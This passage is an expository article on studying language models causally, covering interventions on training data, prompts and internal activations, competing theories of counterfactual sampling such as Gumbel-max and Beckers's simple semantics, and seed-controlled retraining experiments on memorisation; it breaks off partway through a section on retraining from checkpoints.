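# Language models as causal systems: what interventions on training, text and internal states show

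## What it means to treat a language model as a causal system

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for each possible next piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Everything a model produces follows from its training data, the text it has been given and some random draws. Researchers can therefore ask what caused a result and what would have happened otherwise, as doctors do about a drug or economists about a tax. They can often answer by experiment, changing one part of the system and running it again.

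### From training text to output

Language models work on tokens, which are whole words or parts of words. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner give the example of "camembert", which might become the tokens "cam", "emb" and "ert".

Training sets the model's weights, the (often billions of) adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes. The weights start out random. A training program feeds the network a batch of text and compares the predicted probabilities with the tokens that actually came next. The result is a loss, a number that grows as the probability of the true next token shrinks. The program then nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, write one such step as

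θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η ∇L(θₜ₋₁, Bₜ)

Here θₜ is the weights after step t, Bₜ is the batch and L is the loss. The gradient ∇L measures how the loss changes with each weight, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Training a large model often takes only one pass through the corpus. Later training on conversations and graded answers changes the data and the loss, but it also works by adjusting the weights.

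After training the weights stay fixed. When a user enters a prompt, the network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at a given layer and token position is an internal state, or activation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, describe the update at layer l and position t in a transformer, the standard architecture, as a sum:

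zₜˡ = zₜˡ⁻¹ + aₜˡ + mₜˡ

The old state is zₜˡ⁻¹. The attention term aₜˡ brings in information from the same and earlier positions, and mₜˡ comes from a small network that works on one position alone. After the last layer, the model converts the final state into one score per token in its vocabulary, then turns these scores into probabilities.

Nothing so far involves chance. Chance enters when the program samples, that is, draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. It appends the token to the text and runs the network again. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw favours likely tokens, and at temperature 0 the program always takes the likeliest one. The whole process forms one chain:

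training data → weights → internal states → token probabilities → sampled token

The prompt enters the chain by affecting the internal states, and each sampled token is added to the text for the next pass. Researchers intervene on this chain in three places, and in each they need to specify a unit (the thing they treat), a treatment (what they do to it) and an outcome (what they measure).

| Place | Unit | Treatment | Outcome |
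|---|---|---|---|
| Training | One training example, or one whole training run | Including or leaving out the example, or changing some property of the corpus | Log-probability of the example under the trained model, or a test score |
| Text | One prompt, or one output so far | Changing a word, an instruction or a step of written reasoning | Probability of a given next token, or the final answer |
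| Internal states | One forward pass on one text | Replacing, removing or shifting the vector at a chosen layer and position | Change in the scores of candidate tokens |

Training, text and internal states are not quite the only places to intervene on a language model. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, also count direct edits to a finished model's weights, which change the same variable as training but use no new training data.

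### The vocabulary of causes

In a structural causal model, some variables take their values from outside the model and determine all the others, each of which is a fixed function of its direct causes. An intervention, written do(Z = z′), sets the variable Z to z′ regardless of its usual causes and leaves every other function unchanged. McGrath and colleagues treat a transformer as such a model. The prompt comes from outside and determines the internal states and output scores, and the network's computational graph is the causal graph. If a system involves chance, each random draw is another outside variable.

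*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a hard intervention, which fixes a variable to a constant, from a soft one, which replaces the function that computes it. Overwriting an internal state with a stored vector is a hard intervention. Steering, which adds a fixed vector to whatever the layer computed, is a soft one because the resulting state still depends on the prompt.

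Studying a language model as a causal system is different from asking whether it can reason about causes in the world. McGrath and colleagues state explicitly that they do not claim that models can. A model that failed every question about smoking and cancer could still be studied causally, as a thermostat can. Research on causal reasoning is a separate literature, but its similar vocabulary can cause confusion. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) starts from an idealised model that could answer any question about an altered world coherently, and trains real models towards it. The survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026) uses "intervention" for a change described in a text, and notes that this differs from manipulating the process that generates the data.

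A second vocabulary, potential outcomes, comes from statistics. The potential outcome Y(a) is the result a unit would show under treatment a. With two treatments, 0 and 1, the effect on one unit is Y(1) − Y(0), and the average effect is the mean of that difference over many units. But a unit normally receives only one of the treatments. If a patient takes a pill, we can't observe what would have happened without it. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

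Lesci and colleagues show how the problem arises in training. They define a model's memorisation of a text as the log-probability the model gives that text after training on it, minus the log-probability it would have given if the text had been left out of training. Suppose a model gives a paragraph a log-probability of −40 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and would have given it −43 without training on it. The model's memorisation of the paragraph is then 3 nats, which means that training on the paragraph made it about 20 times more probable. We can compute the −40 from the model, but we can't compute the −43 because the model trained without the paragraph doesn't exist.

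Researchers usually compare units that got a treatment with others that did not, and confounders can distort this comparison. A confounder is a common cause of treatment and outcome, which makes the two vary together even if neither affects the other. For example, phrases that occur often in a corpus may also be short and simple, so a model may predict them well for reasons other than their frequency. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) removes this ambiguity by training networks on artificial languages and intervening on how many times a chosen symbol occurs in the corpus. It plots the results beside those from corpora grouped by how often the symbol happened to occur.

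The estimand is the exact quantity a study is meant to estimate, as distinct from the estimation procedure. An effect is identifiable if the available data, together with stated assumptions, determine it uniquely. *A Primer on Deep Learning for Causal Inference* (2021) lists the usual assumptions for observational data. The central one is that, among units with the same measured characteristics, the treatment is unrelated to the potential outcomes, which is false if there is an unmeasured confounder.

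### Three kinds of question about one direction

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions onto a ladder with three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. Answering a question on one rung takes stronger evidence than answering one on the rung below. A model that labels reviews as positive or negative is a convenient example because several groups have looked for a "sentiment direction" in such models, which is a line through the space of internal states along which positive and negative texts separate.

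**Association** means that a state's position along the direction predicts the sentiment of the text. Researchers test for it by training a probe, a simple classifier that takes internal states as input. Joshi and colleagues imagine a probe that reaches 92% accuracy on states from layer 12. Such a result would show that sentiment can be decoded from those states, but not that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Good enough equipment might recover the word they spelled from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word.

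In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) extracted eight emotion directions from two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 3 billion weights. Probes given only a tweet's position along those directions labelled 88.66% and 90.70% of tweets correctly, compared with 53% to 54% for random directions. A classifier given only the smaller model's own preference between the two labels got 85.88% of tweets right, and adding the emotion scores raised this to 92.14%. This is good evidence that a model's internal states can hold decodable information about sentiment that its answer does not reflect.

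A confounder could also make a probe succeed. Suppose a review contains "5/5", and an early layer passes this information by separate routes to the state under study and to the output. The state would then predict the label even if changing the state had no effect on the output.

An intervention can test whether changing a model's internal state along a direction changes the label it gives. Khan and colleagues added a vector to the state, 5% as long as the state itself and pointing from negative emotions towards positive ones. They then measured the log-probability of "positive" minus that of "negative". In the larger model, on tweets, the vector raised this margin by 1.21 nats, which multiplies the odds of "positive" by more than three. The strongest of 50 random directions moved it by 0.59. However, the 1.21-nat result depended on first removing patterns common in neutral text. The unprocessed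 direction moved the margin by only 0.28 nats, well within the range of the random directions.

Researchers can also remove the direction, an operation called ablation. Here published results for sentences from film reviews, all from the same collection, differ enormously:

- *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that ablation destroyed 76% of the accuracy above chance.
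- Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, found losses of 5.5, 15.8 and 37.2 percentage points in three models, against at most 0.88 points for random directions.
- Khan and colleagues found losses of only about 0.6 points beyond those from random removal, and these did not survive correction for multiple tests.

The studies used different models and directions, so some spread in their results is expected. Their methods also differed. Radwan removed one direction at every layer and every token, while Khan and colleagues removed a space of up to seven dimensions at a single layer. The controls differed too. In Khan and colleagues' first comparison on tweets, the smaller model lost 9.33 points when they removed the emotion space and 0.78 when they removed a random space of equal dimension. But removing the emotion space had disturbed the internal states about six times as much. Once they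 scaled the two disturbances to the same size, removing the emotion space lowered the score by 2.39 points more than removing the random space. Radwan's random directions had the same length as the sentiment direction, but that does not ensure that removing them disturbs the network equally, so unequal disturbance may also explain some of the difference in Radwan's results. Radwan's largest loss took a model from 87.6% to 50.5%, which is chance level, so the score alone does not show whether the ablation removed sentiment information or broke the model more generally.

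Whether an intervention appears to work can also depend on the outcome measured. Radwan could probe Qwen models but could not steer the text they generated, whereas Khan and colleagues shifted the label margin (the difference between two labels' scores) in other Qwen models. Both results can be right, since a change in that margin need not show up in freely generated text.

A **counterfactual** question is about a single case, such as whether the model would have labelled a particular review negative instead of positive if the sentiment component had been missing from its internal state. An average effect is not enough to answer it. When the smaller Qwen model's accuracy fell by 9.33 percentage points, it got 56 fewer tweets right out of 600, but that net figure doesn't show which tweets changed label or how many wrong labels became right.

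To answer a counterfactual question, Pearl first infers from the observed case the background conditions that produced it, then changes the variable in question, and finally recomputes the outcome with the background held fixed. Joshi and colleagues argue that standard activation patching (running the model on one input while replacing an internal state with its value from another) performs only the second step. They also argue that most counterfactual claims about model internals are actually claims about interventions.

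This objection seems too strict for a narrow version of the question. If the label is whichever of two tokens has the higher probability, the background consists of the review and the weights, and both are known. Running the same review again with one vector changed gives the counterfactual label for that change. The objection does apply when the question is about a concept, because "if the model had carried no information that the review was positive" does not specify a particular vector. Removing one direction may also remove some information about the topic, or leave information about sentiment elsewhere in the network. If the model samples its output, answering the question also requires an assumption about the random draws, which the theory in the next section supplies.

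### Easy to rerun, hard to retrain

In most causal inference, researchers cannot see the mechanism or treat the same unit twice. With a trained model whose weights are open, they can do both. Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers can measure and manipulate a network's smallest variables with perfect precision, which they cannot do with weather, brains or economies. A forward pass does not change the weights, so a researcher can run a prompt, change one word or one vector, run it again and observe both potential outcomes. McGrath and colleagues call the situation almost the opposite of real-world causal analysis. Researchers know the causal model down to the last parameter, but it is hard to understand because it has an enormous number of parameters and almost none of them has an obvious meaning.

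Repeating a run exactly takes some care. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial services can return different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. According to a passage quoted by Willison (2025), the main reason is that servers process requests in batches whose size varies with load, and batch size slightly affects the arithmetic. Researchers who run the model themselves can prevent this. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a mode that makes runs repeatable, including sampled ones if the user fixes the random seed, with an average slowdown of about 34%.

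In principle, a developer could observe the −43 nats of the earlier example by retraining the model from the same starting weights, on the same data in the same order, with one paragraph removed. But a full training run of a large model is expensive and usually happens only once. *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction* (2022) makes the same point about training settings: each retrained network would reveal another potential outcome, but when retraining costs too much, the fundamental problem of causal inference applies again.

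Retraining many smaller models is feasible, but it may not show how a text affected one particular model. Lesci and colleagues note that earlier studies of memorisation averaged over many training runs, some with a given text and some without it. Such an average describes what an architecture tends to memorise under a given training procedure. A publisher who wants to know whether a particular chatbot memorised a book needs to know the book's effect in that chatbot's own training run.

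## Theory: what a model that samples would have said to another prompt

Suppose a user asks a chatbot "What is your favourite colour?" and gets the answer "blue". What would the answer have been if the user had typed "Name your favourite colour" instead? At temperature 0 the output is a function of the prompt, so we can find out by running the other prompt. Above temperature 0, running the other prompt produces one random draw, and it isn't obvious that this draw is what the user would have got on that occasion.

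Researchers disagree about whether a model's answer of "blue" to one prompt is evidence about what it would have answered to another. Two research groups treat it as evidence, because they hold the random draws fixed while changing the prompt. Sander Beckers, of University College London, argues that it is not evidence, and that a fresh run of the other prompt already answers the question. The two positions give different results if, for example, the original prompt gives blue with probability 0.6 and red with 0.4, and the alternative prompt gives blue with 0.7 and red with 0.3.

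### Reusing the random draws

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, and Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, developed the same basic method independently. They move all the chance in sampling into separate noise variables. For each position in the text, the program draws a noise value U(t) for every token t in the vocabulary. The draws come from the Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x)). The program then outputs the token with the highest total

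log p(t) + U(t)

where p(t) is the model's probability for t. This rule, known as the Gumbel-max trick, selects each token with exactly the probability p(t), so its outputs have the same distribution as those of any other correct sampler. But prompt and noise together now determine the output, which makes the model a structural causal model. Pearl's three steps therefore apply, with the noise as the background to infer and hold fixed.

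If the noise is 0.2 for blue and 0.9 for red, then under the original prompt blue totals −0.51 + 0.2 = −0.31 and red totals −0.92 + 0.9 = −0.02, so the model answers red. Under the alternative prompt, with the same noise, blue totals −0.16 and red −0.30, so the model would have answered blue.

A researcher has to know the noise to reuse it. Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at each token so the program can regenerate the noise. Ravfogel and colleagues can also start from text whose noise was not recorded. At each position, they draw a plausible total of log-probability plus noise for the chosen token. They then draw totals for all the other tokens from Gumbel distributions cut off at that value, since the chosen token must have had the highest total. Subtracting the log-probabilities leaves the noise. Many noise values fit the same text, so repeating the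 procedure gives a spread of possible counterfactuals.

In the colour example, only the difference between the two noise terms (red's minus blue's) matters. The original prompt produces blue when this difference is below 0.41, which happens with probability 0.6. The alternative prompt produces blue when it is below 0.85, which happens with probability 0.7.

- **If the user got blue**, the difference was below 0.41 and so also below 0.85. The alternative prompt would have produced blue with certainty.
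- **If the user got red**, the difference was above 0.41. The alternative prompt would have produced blue only if the difference lay between 0.41 and 0.85. That band has probability 0.1, out of the 0.4 for red, so the answer is 0.25.

The certainty about blue follows from a property called counterfactual stability. Let p be the old distribution, p′ the new one and t the observed token. Stability requires that if

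p′(t)/p(t) ≥ p′(s)/p(s)

for some other token s, then the counterfactual token is not s. In other words, a change of prompt can switch the output from t to s only if it raised the probability of s by a larger factor. The change here multiplies blue's probability by 1.17 and red's by 0.75, so red can turn into blue but blue can't turn into red. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that the method always makes the observed token more probable than it would be in a fresh run. In the example, having got blue raises its probability from 0.7 to 1, and having got red raises red's from 0.3 to 0.75.

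Longer texts diverge because, once one token differs, the model computes all later probabilities from a different context. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B-Instruct, a small open model, write a story about Captain Lyra, then changed her name to Maeve in the opening sentence. When the model sampled with new noise, the continuation differed from the original after a few words. When it reused the original noise, the whole next sentence matched before the story diverged towards a different ending, in which Maeve gets her lost love back instead of losing everything. Across 4,000 altered outputs per model, reusing the noise kept the text closer to the original on average than drawing new noise.

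Ravfogel and colleagues cite a uniqueness result to support their choice of Gumbel noise. If a sampler adds independent noise from a single distribution to each token's score and picks the highest total, and there are more than two tokens, then only Gumbel noise reproduces the model's probabilities. But a sampler doesn't have to work this way. Another textbook method lays the tokens' probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and picks the token where a random point lands. Reusing that point gives the same counterfactuals as Gumbel-max when there are two tokens, but with three or more, the counterfactuals can depend on the order in which the tokens are listed. Ravfogel and colleagues reject the method for that reason, while acknowledging that other stable samplers exist and can give different counterfactuals. They justify the noise model mainly by its long use in research on human choice,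 which is a reason to try it first but not evidence about how chatbots work.

### Beckers's simple semantics

Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, leaves out the noise variables. A nondeterministic causal model consists of variables, a graph of their direct causes without loops, and a probability distribution for each variable given its direct causes. Chance is part of the mechanism itself. To evaluate a counterfactual, Beckers applies two rules:

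1. Wherever a variable's direct causes all have the values they actually had, the variable keeps the value it actually had.
2. Wherever at least one direct cause has a different value, the variable follows its ordinary probabilities, and the observation makes no difference.

In a language model, the direct causes of each token are all the tokens before it, including the prompt. If the prompt differs anywhere, then no later token has the direct causes it actually had, and rule 2 covers the entire output. Writing x and y for the actual prompt and output, and x\* and y\* for the counterfactual ones, Beckers proves that

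P\*(y\* | x, y, x\*) = P(y\* | x\*) whenever x\* ≠ x

He calls this the simple semantics. In the colour example, it gives blue a probability of 0.7 under the alternative prompt, whichever colour the user actually got. The proof works only if every token depends on the whole text so far. In many models of sequential decisions, the next state depends only on the current state and action, so a counterfactual path can rejoin the actual one, and the result does not hold.

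Beckers bases his argument for the semantics on what kind of thing a language model is. On a *literal* reading, it is a program on a deterministic machine, and its "random" numbers come from a formula and a starting value, the seed. If the program takes its seed from the clock, then "What would it have answered to the other prompt?" and "What would it have answered to the other prompt on Wednesday instead of Tuesday?" can have quite different answers, even though the day is irrelevant to what people want to know. On an *idealised* reading, the model draws tokens from the probabilities it computes, and how the machine imitates chance is irrelevant. Beckers thinks people intend language models to be understood this way, and notes that computer scientists usually interpret programs involving chance similarly.

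Beckers objects that the Gumbel-max method fits neither reading. It includes a sampler in the causal model, as the literal reading does, but lets researchers replace that sampler with a more convenient one and still call it the same model. The choice of sampler also affects the counterfactual probabilities in ways that stability alone does not require. In his example, three possible outputs have probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 under the actual input and 0.4, 0 and 0.6 under the counterfactual one. If the second output occurred, the simple semantics gives 0.4, 0 and 0.6, which already satisfies stability, while Gumbel-max gives 0.35, 0 and 0.65. Beckers says that nothing in the observation justifies this shift toward the third output.

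That is too strong. If the noise is real, we can infer from the middle output's win that neither of the other two drew exceptionally high noise. Without such draws, the likelier of those two wins more often than it otherwise would. But the size of this tilt depends on choosing Gumbel-max over other stable samplers, so the objection of arbitrariness still holds.

*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) connects this issue to an older dispute between Pearl and the statistician Philip Dawid. Pearl assumes that we can always make a probabilistic causal model deterministic by adding unobserved variables. Dawid objects that these variables often correspond to nothing real, and concludes that counterfactuals built on them are meaningless. Beckers agrees that the variables often correspond to nothing real, but rejects Dawid's conclusion. He argues that if a model already contains all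 the causes of an outcome, any remaining variation is genuine chance, and the potential outcomes must be independent of each other. Because we build AI systems, he counts them among the cases where we can know that a model is complete.

I think the weak point is the jump between the two rules. If the user had typed exactly the same prompt, the answer would certainly have been blue under rule 1. With a stray space that barely changes the probabilities, it would have been red about 40% of the time under rule 2. Beckers can reply that any change of prompt means a new draw. But someone who asks whether the space mattered wants the answer "no", and Gumbel-max comes much closer to giving it.

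The objection that the method changes the sampler is also somewhat weaker in practice. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) report that the default sampler in PyTorch, a software library used by many language models, already implements the Gumbel-max rule. For a model that uses this sampler, the method describes the actual computation, including the noise values. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026), which applies Gumbel-max counterfactuals to AI agents whose users edit their instructions, therefore treats the sampling equation as the agent's true operation. Beckers would still ask why we should hold the noise fixed rather than some other factor, such as the time of day.

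### Why output data cannot settle it

Both methods agree on everything a user can observe. Under Gumbel-max, the alternative prompt gives blue with an overall probability of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.7. Under the simple semantics it is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.7. They differ only in how they pair the answers to the two prompts:

| Answer to original prompt | Answer to alternative prompt | Gumbel-max | Simple semantics |
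|---|---|---|---|
| blue | blue | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| blue | red | 0 | 0.18 |
| red | blue | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| red | red | 0.30 | 0.12 |

A researcher who ran each prompt a million times would learn only that blue comes up 60% of the time with one prompt and 70% with the other. Fixing the seed pairs each answer to one prompt with an answer to the other, but the pairs show what one sampler does with a given seed. Another sampler with identical probabilities could pair the answers differently.

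Data do limit the possibilities. Balke and Pearl (1994), in *Counterfactual Probabilities*, showed how to compute bounds on a counterfactual when only probabilities are known. In the colour example, if the user got blue, the probability that the alternative prompt would also have given blue is between 0.5 and 1. If the user got red, the probability that it would have given blue is between 0.25 and 1. Gumbel-max gives 1 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, the values that make the two answers most likely to match.

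The same problem arises in medicine. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) discusses a trial in which 49% of treated patients and 21% of untreated patients recover. The treatment helps on average, but these results are consistent with anywhere from 0 to 21% of patients recovering only if they are not treated.

Watson and Beckers also prove that, for a cause and an effect with two values each, deterministic and nondeterministic models allow exactly the same joint distributions over the cause and both potential outcomes. This narrows the philosophical gap, because someone who prefers nondeterministic models can still get the Gumbel-max answers by including the noise as a hidden variable that affects the output. The two sides therefore disagree about whether the noise belongs in the model. If it doesn't, and nothing else is hidden, the simple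 semantics follows. When treatment and outcome have hidden common causes, nondeterministic models generally yield ranges too. *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Lally, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this situation in a simulated sepsis-treatment problem, where an unobserved factor affects the whole course of events.

Beckers gets stability without noise by discarding the outputs that stability rules out and rescaling the remaining probabilities. This does not reproduce Gumbel-max, and it has a problem that he does not mention. If the user got blue, only blue survives, with probability 1. If the user got red, both colours survive and blue keeps its probability of 0.7. Averaged over the original answers, blue then has a probability of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.88, although the alternative prompt gives blue 70% of the time. The rescaled numbers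 may be useful as a filter, but they can't all be correct about what would have happened. With two possible answers, the probability of blue for a user who got red must be 0.25 to satisfy both stability and the true 70%.

### What the methods have been good for

Beckers explicitly grants that stability is useful for comparing models with fewer samples. Corvelo Benz and colleagues change the model instead of the prompt, and give both models the same noise so that neither has better luck. Suppose the correct answer is blue, and one model gives it with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.7. With separate noise, the difference between their scores on one run has a variance of 0.24 + 0.21 = 0.45. With shared noise, the models disagree only 10% of the time and the variance falls to 0.09, so a fifth as many runs would give the same precision.

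In the experiments, the reductions in sample size were smaller but still large. For two Llama models with about 1 and 3 billion weights, answering multiple-choice questions in computer science, shared noise reached an error of about 0.034 with 40% fewer samples. The reduction was up to 75% for sufficiently similar models, but there was almost no reduction for very different ones. The average difference in scores is the same however we pair the runs, so shared noise is a purely statistical device here, and its benefit does not depend on which view of counterfactuals is right. Prompt experiments that estimate average effects also need no theory of the noise.

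Win rates, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's answer, do depend on whether the models share noise. In the example, the weaker model beats the stronger one 18% of the time with separate noise and never with shared noise. Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared six Llama models on 500 questions, with GPT-4o as the judge. With separate noise, an 8-billion-weight model and a compressed copy of it tied for first place, with win rates of 38.6% and 38.3%. With shared noise, the rates were 36.7% and 35.6%, and the original ranked first alone. They suggest that an advantage found with separate noise may not be genuine. I think the two procedures measure different things, and separate noise matches what happens when a user sends a query to two chatbots.

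Regenerating a model's text after an edit can reveal the edit's side effects. Ravfogel and colleagues edited GPT2-XL, an older model, to place the Louvre in Rome. They had the original model continue 500 openings of Wikipedia sentences unrelated to the edit, inferred the noise behind each continuation, and reused it to regenerate the text with the edited model. The continuations changed by 10–15%, measured by edit distance (the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions, relative to length), although an edit that affected only the Louvre's location should have left them unchanged. This edit was the most precise of the interventions they tried, which also included steering and instruction tuning.

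The edit has side effects whatever the noise model, because if it had left the model's probabilities on these texts unchanged, the same noise would have reproduced the texts exactly. The 10–15% figure does depend on the noise model, and it includes the knock-on changes after the first altered token. Among the counterfactual versions of 75 sentences that originally put the Louvre in Paris, 54.6% said Rome and 45.4% still said Paris. Some versions also changed other details. In one, a museum founded in Paris in 1308 by Bernard le Gendre became a museum founded in Rome in 1108 by Pope Hadrian. Beckers's paper considers only changes to the prompt and leaves edits to the model for later work.

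Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B-Instruct invent census records, and analysed 114 fictional people. Median income was identical for men and women. They then switched each person's sex and regenerated the rest of the record with the same noise. Income stayed the same or fell for most men, and stayed the same or rose for most women. These results compare each record with its altered version, so here the choice of noise model does affect them. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) generates altered versions of student writing and uses the recovered noise to control how closely they resemble the original, which requires no view about what would really have happened.

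**Explaining an output.** A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the input that would have made a large difference to the output. Beckers argues that stability hinders the search for such explanations because it favours outputs close to the actual one. Suppose the user got blue and a slightly reworded prompt gives blue a probability of 0.55. Under Gumbel-max, the probability that the answer would have changed is about 8%; under the simple semantics, it is 45%. But rerunning the original prompt gives red 40% of the time, so most of that 45% reflects chance rather than the rewording. Both methods rank rewordings that lower blue's probability below 0.6 in the same order, so stability makes the effects look smaller here without hiding the best explanation. The rankings could differ for longer outputs. Beckers proposes a filter that keeps only outputs that are sufficiently different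 from the actual one and at least as probable under their own prompt, but he has yet to implement it.

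## Experiments that change the training data and train again

If a model is small enough, researchers can run the same training program twice with one change to the data and compare the results. In the earlier example, this would give the missing figure, the −43 nats from a model that never saw the paragraph. Influence functions and other methods that need less compute are meant to approximate what this experiment measures directly.

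The two runs must be alike in everything but the data. Architecture, learning rate and number of steps are easy to copy, but randomness is harder to control. The random seed determines the initial weights and the order of the data. Researchers can train several models per condition with different seeds and compare averages. They can also give the altered and unaltered runs the same seed and compare them as a pair. The paired runs share their random draws, like the two answers under Gumbel-max, so the difference between them is the effect of changing the data in one particular run.

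### How much results vary with the seed

To tell whether a change in the training data affected a model, we need to know how much two models trained on the same data would differ. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) tests this for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, the choice of questions alone gives a margin of error of about 3.4 percentage points. Changing only the random seed moved the scores roughly twice as much. Two models fine-tuned on the same data could therefore easily differ by five points.

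Training from scratch can give more consistent results. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), five models with 300 million weights, differing only in seed, had losses with a standard deviation of 0.0082. Varying only the initial weights gave 0.0076, and varying only the data order gave 0.0072. Either source alone therefore produced nearly as much variation as both together, whereas independent, additive effects would have given a combined standard deviation of about 0.0105. This suggests that even a small disturbance is enough to change the course of training.

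Average loss can also hide disagreement about particular words. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) reports that models differing only in seed first become more alike during training, then diverge sharply. Only the larger models slowly converge again. Agreement is weaker on rare words and content words than on frequent words and function words such as "the". Experiments on facts mostly concern names and other rare words, so they may need more seeds than the average loss suggests.

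Randomly selecting the training data can add to the variation between training runs. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) includes models with 3.33 billion weights trained on random selections from a web corpus. Their benchmark scores had a standard deviation of 0.09 points across training seeds but 0.45 across selections. Training on one selection with different seeds would have missed most of that variation.

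The number of seeds an experiment needs depends on the size of the effect. In *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026), fine-tuning a small model on data that amplified a grammatical pattern shifted the model's preference by 0.66 to 0.84 across five seeds. Control data shifted it by at most 0.06, so even one seed would have shown the effect. Comparing each run with a baseline run that has the same seed can also reduce the number of seeds needed. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the baseline score varied by 0.5 points across three seeds, but the gain from first training on an artificial language varied by only 0.2 points, from 1.7 to 1.9.

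### One passage in one batch

Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, ran the experiment for a single training example. They trained 32 GPT-2 models, each with 124 million weights, on about 2.5 billion tokens of web text. Each of the 9,536 training steps used a batch of 256 rows, and each row held 1,024 tokens. At step 200, when the learning rate had just reached its peak, they replaced one row with a fixed text containing a 194-token passage. They used eight seeds for each of four conditions:

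- a passage about Gizmo Harrington, an invented pianist for the Beatles
- a passage about Jimmie Nicol, who really did stand in for Ringo Starr in 1964, and whose full name occurs four times in the training corpus
- a passage of random keyboard characters
- no replacement, which gives each of the other three runs an untouched "twin"

Within each seed, all four models had the same weights, bit for bit, until the replacement. Speck and Shepard checked this by comparing hashes of the weights at step 199, which are short fingerprints that change if any bit does. The hashes matched within each seed, even across two machines. Training was also deterministic afterwards, so every later difference between a model and its twin must come from the replaced row, and the study therefore contains 24 measured counterfactuals.

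Comparing a model with the twin is a poor test of whether the model learned the passage, because the twin also wasn't trained on the rest of the replaced row. Speck and Shepard instead scored the two fluent-passage models on the same passage, which only one of them had been trained on. This is a form of difference-in-differences in which the twin cancels out. The table gives the advantage of the model trained on the passage, in nats per token.

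| Passage | 50 steps later | Final step | Minimum detectable effect at final step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington (invented) | 0.039 | 0.0095 | 0.025 |
| Nicol (real) | 0.044 | −0.0093 | 0.079 |

After fifty steps, the advantage appeared in all eight seeds for both passages. For the Harrington passage it was 0.039 nats per token, or about 7.5 nats over the whole passage, which means one exposure had made the passage almost 2,000 times more probable. At the final step, neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.25 and p = 0.71).

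An experiment with noisy outcomes or few seeds can miss a large effect, so those null results need to be read alongside the last column, which gives the minimum detectable effect. This is the smallest true effect that an experiment would find 80% of the time at the usual 5% significance level. With eight seeds, it is about 3.3 × s/√8, where s is the standard deviation of the paired differences across seeds.

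For the Harrington passage, the early advantage of 0.039 was well above the 0.025 that the final test could detect, so it must have shrunk. But the reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.01 to 0.03, so more than half of the original effect may have remained. For the Nicol passage, the early advantage was 0.044, and the final test could reliably detect only effects of 0.079 or more. The interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.05, so the full advantage might still have been there. The word "lost" in the title is therefore justified for the Harrington passage, if it means substantial forgetting, but unproven for the Nicol passage.

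Replacing the row also had lasting effects unrelated to remembering its content. By the end of training, the distance between a model's weights and its twin's was 44% of the distance between two twins with different seeds. Yet the model and its twin still behaved much alike. Speck and Shepard mixed the weights of two models in varying proportions and measured how far the mixture's loss rose above the straight line between the two models' losses. This rise, called the loss barrier, averaged 0.148 for a model and its twin, and 4.93 for twins with different seeds.

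Training on random characters moved the weights about as far as training on either story did. Most of the movement therefore seems to reflect training's sensitivity to any disturbance, so distance in weight space is a bad measure of what a model learned from an example.

Speck and Shepard registered in advance a comparison of the loss barriers produced by the real and invented passages. The difference was 0.0068, below the minimum detectable effect of 0.032. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because Nicol's story is both true and present elsewhere in the corpus, and there was only one pair of passages. The tests of whether models remembered the passages were exploratory. Sharing a seed barely reduced the noise in the barrier comparison, so Speck and Shepard say they would use any further runs to test new passages, which take the same compute as new seeds and would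 make the result more general.

### Rewriting history from a checkpoint

Retraining from the beginning is unnecessary if the question concerns a later stretch of training. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, start from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model partway through training. Their method has three stages:

1. Select test items that show the behaviour of interest, such as facts the model has just learned.
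2. Find documents in the next stretch of training data that might cause it.
3. Change those documents, retrain from the checkpoint over the altered stretch, and test the model again.

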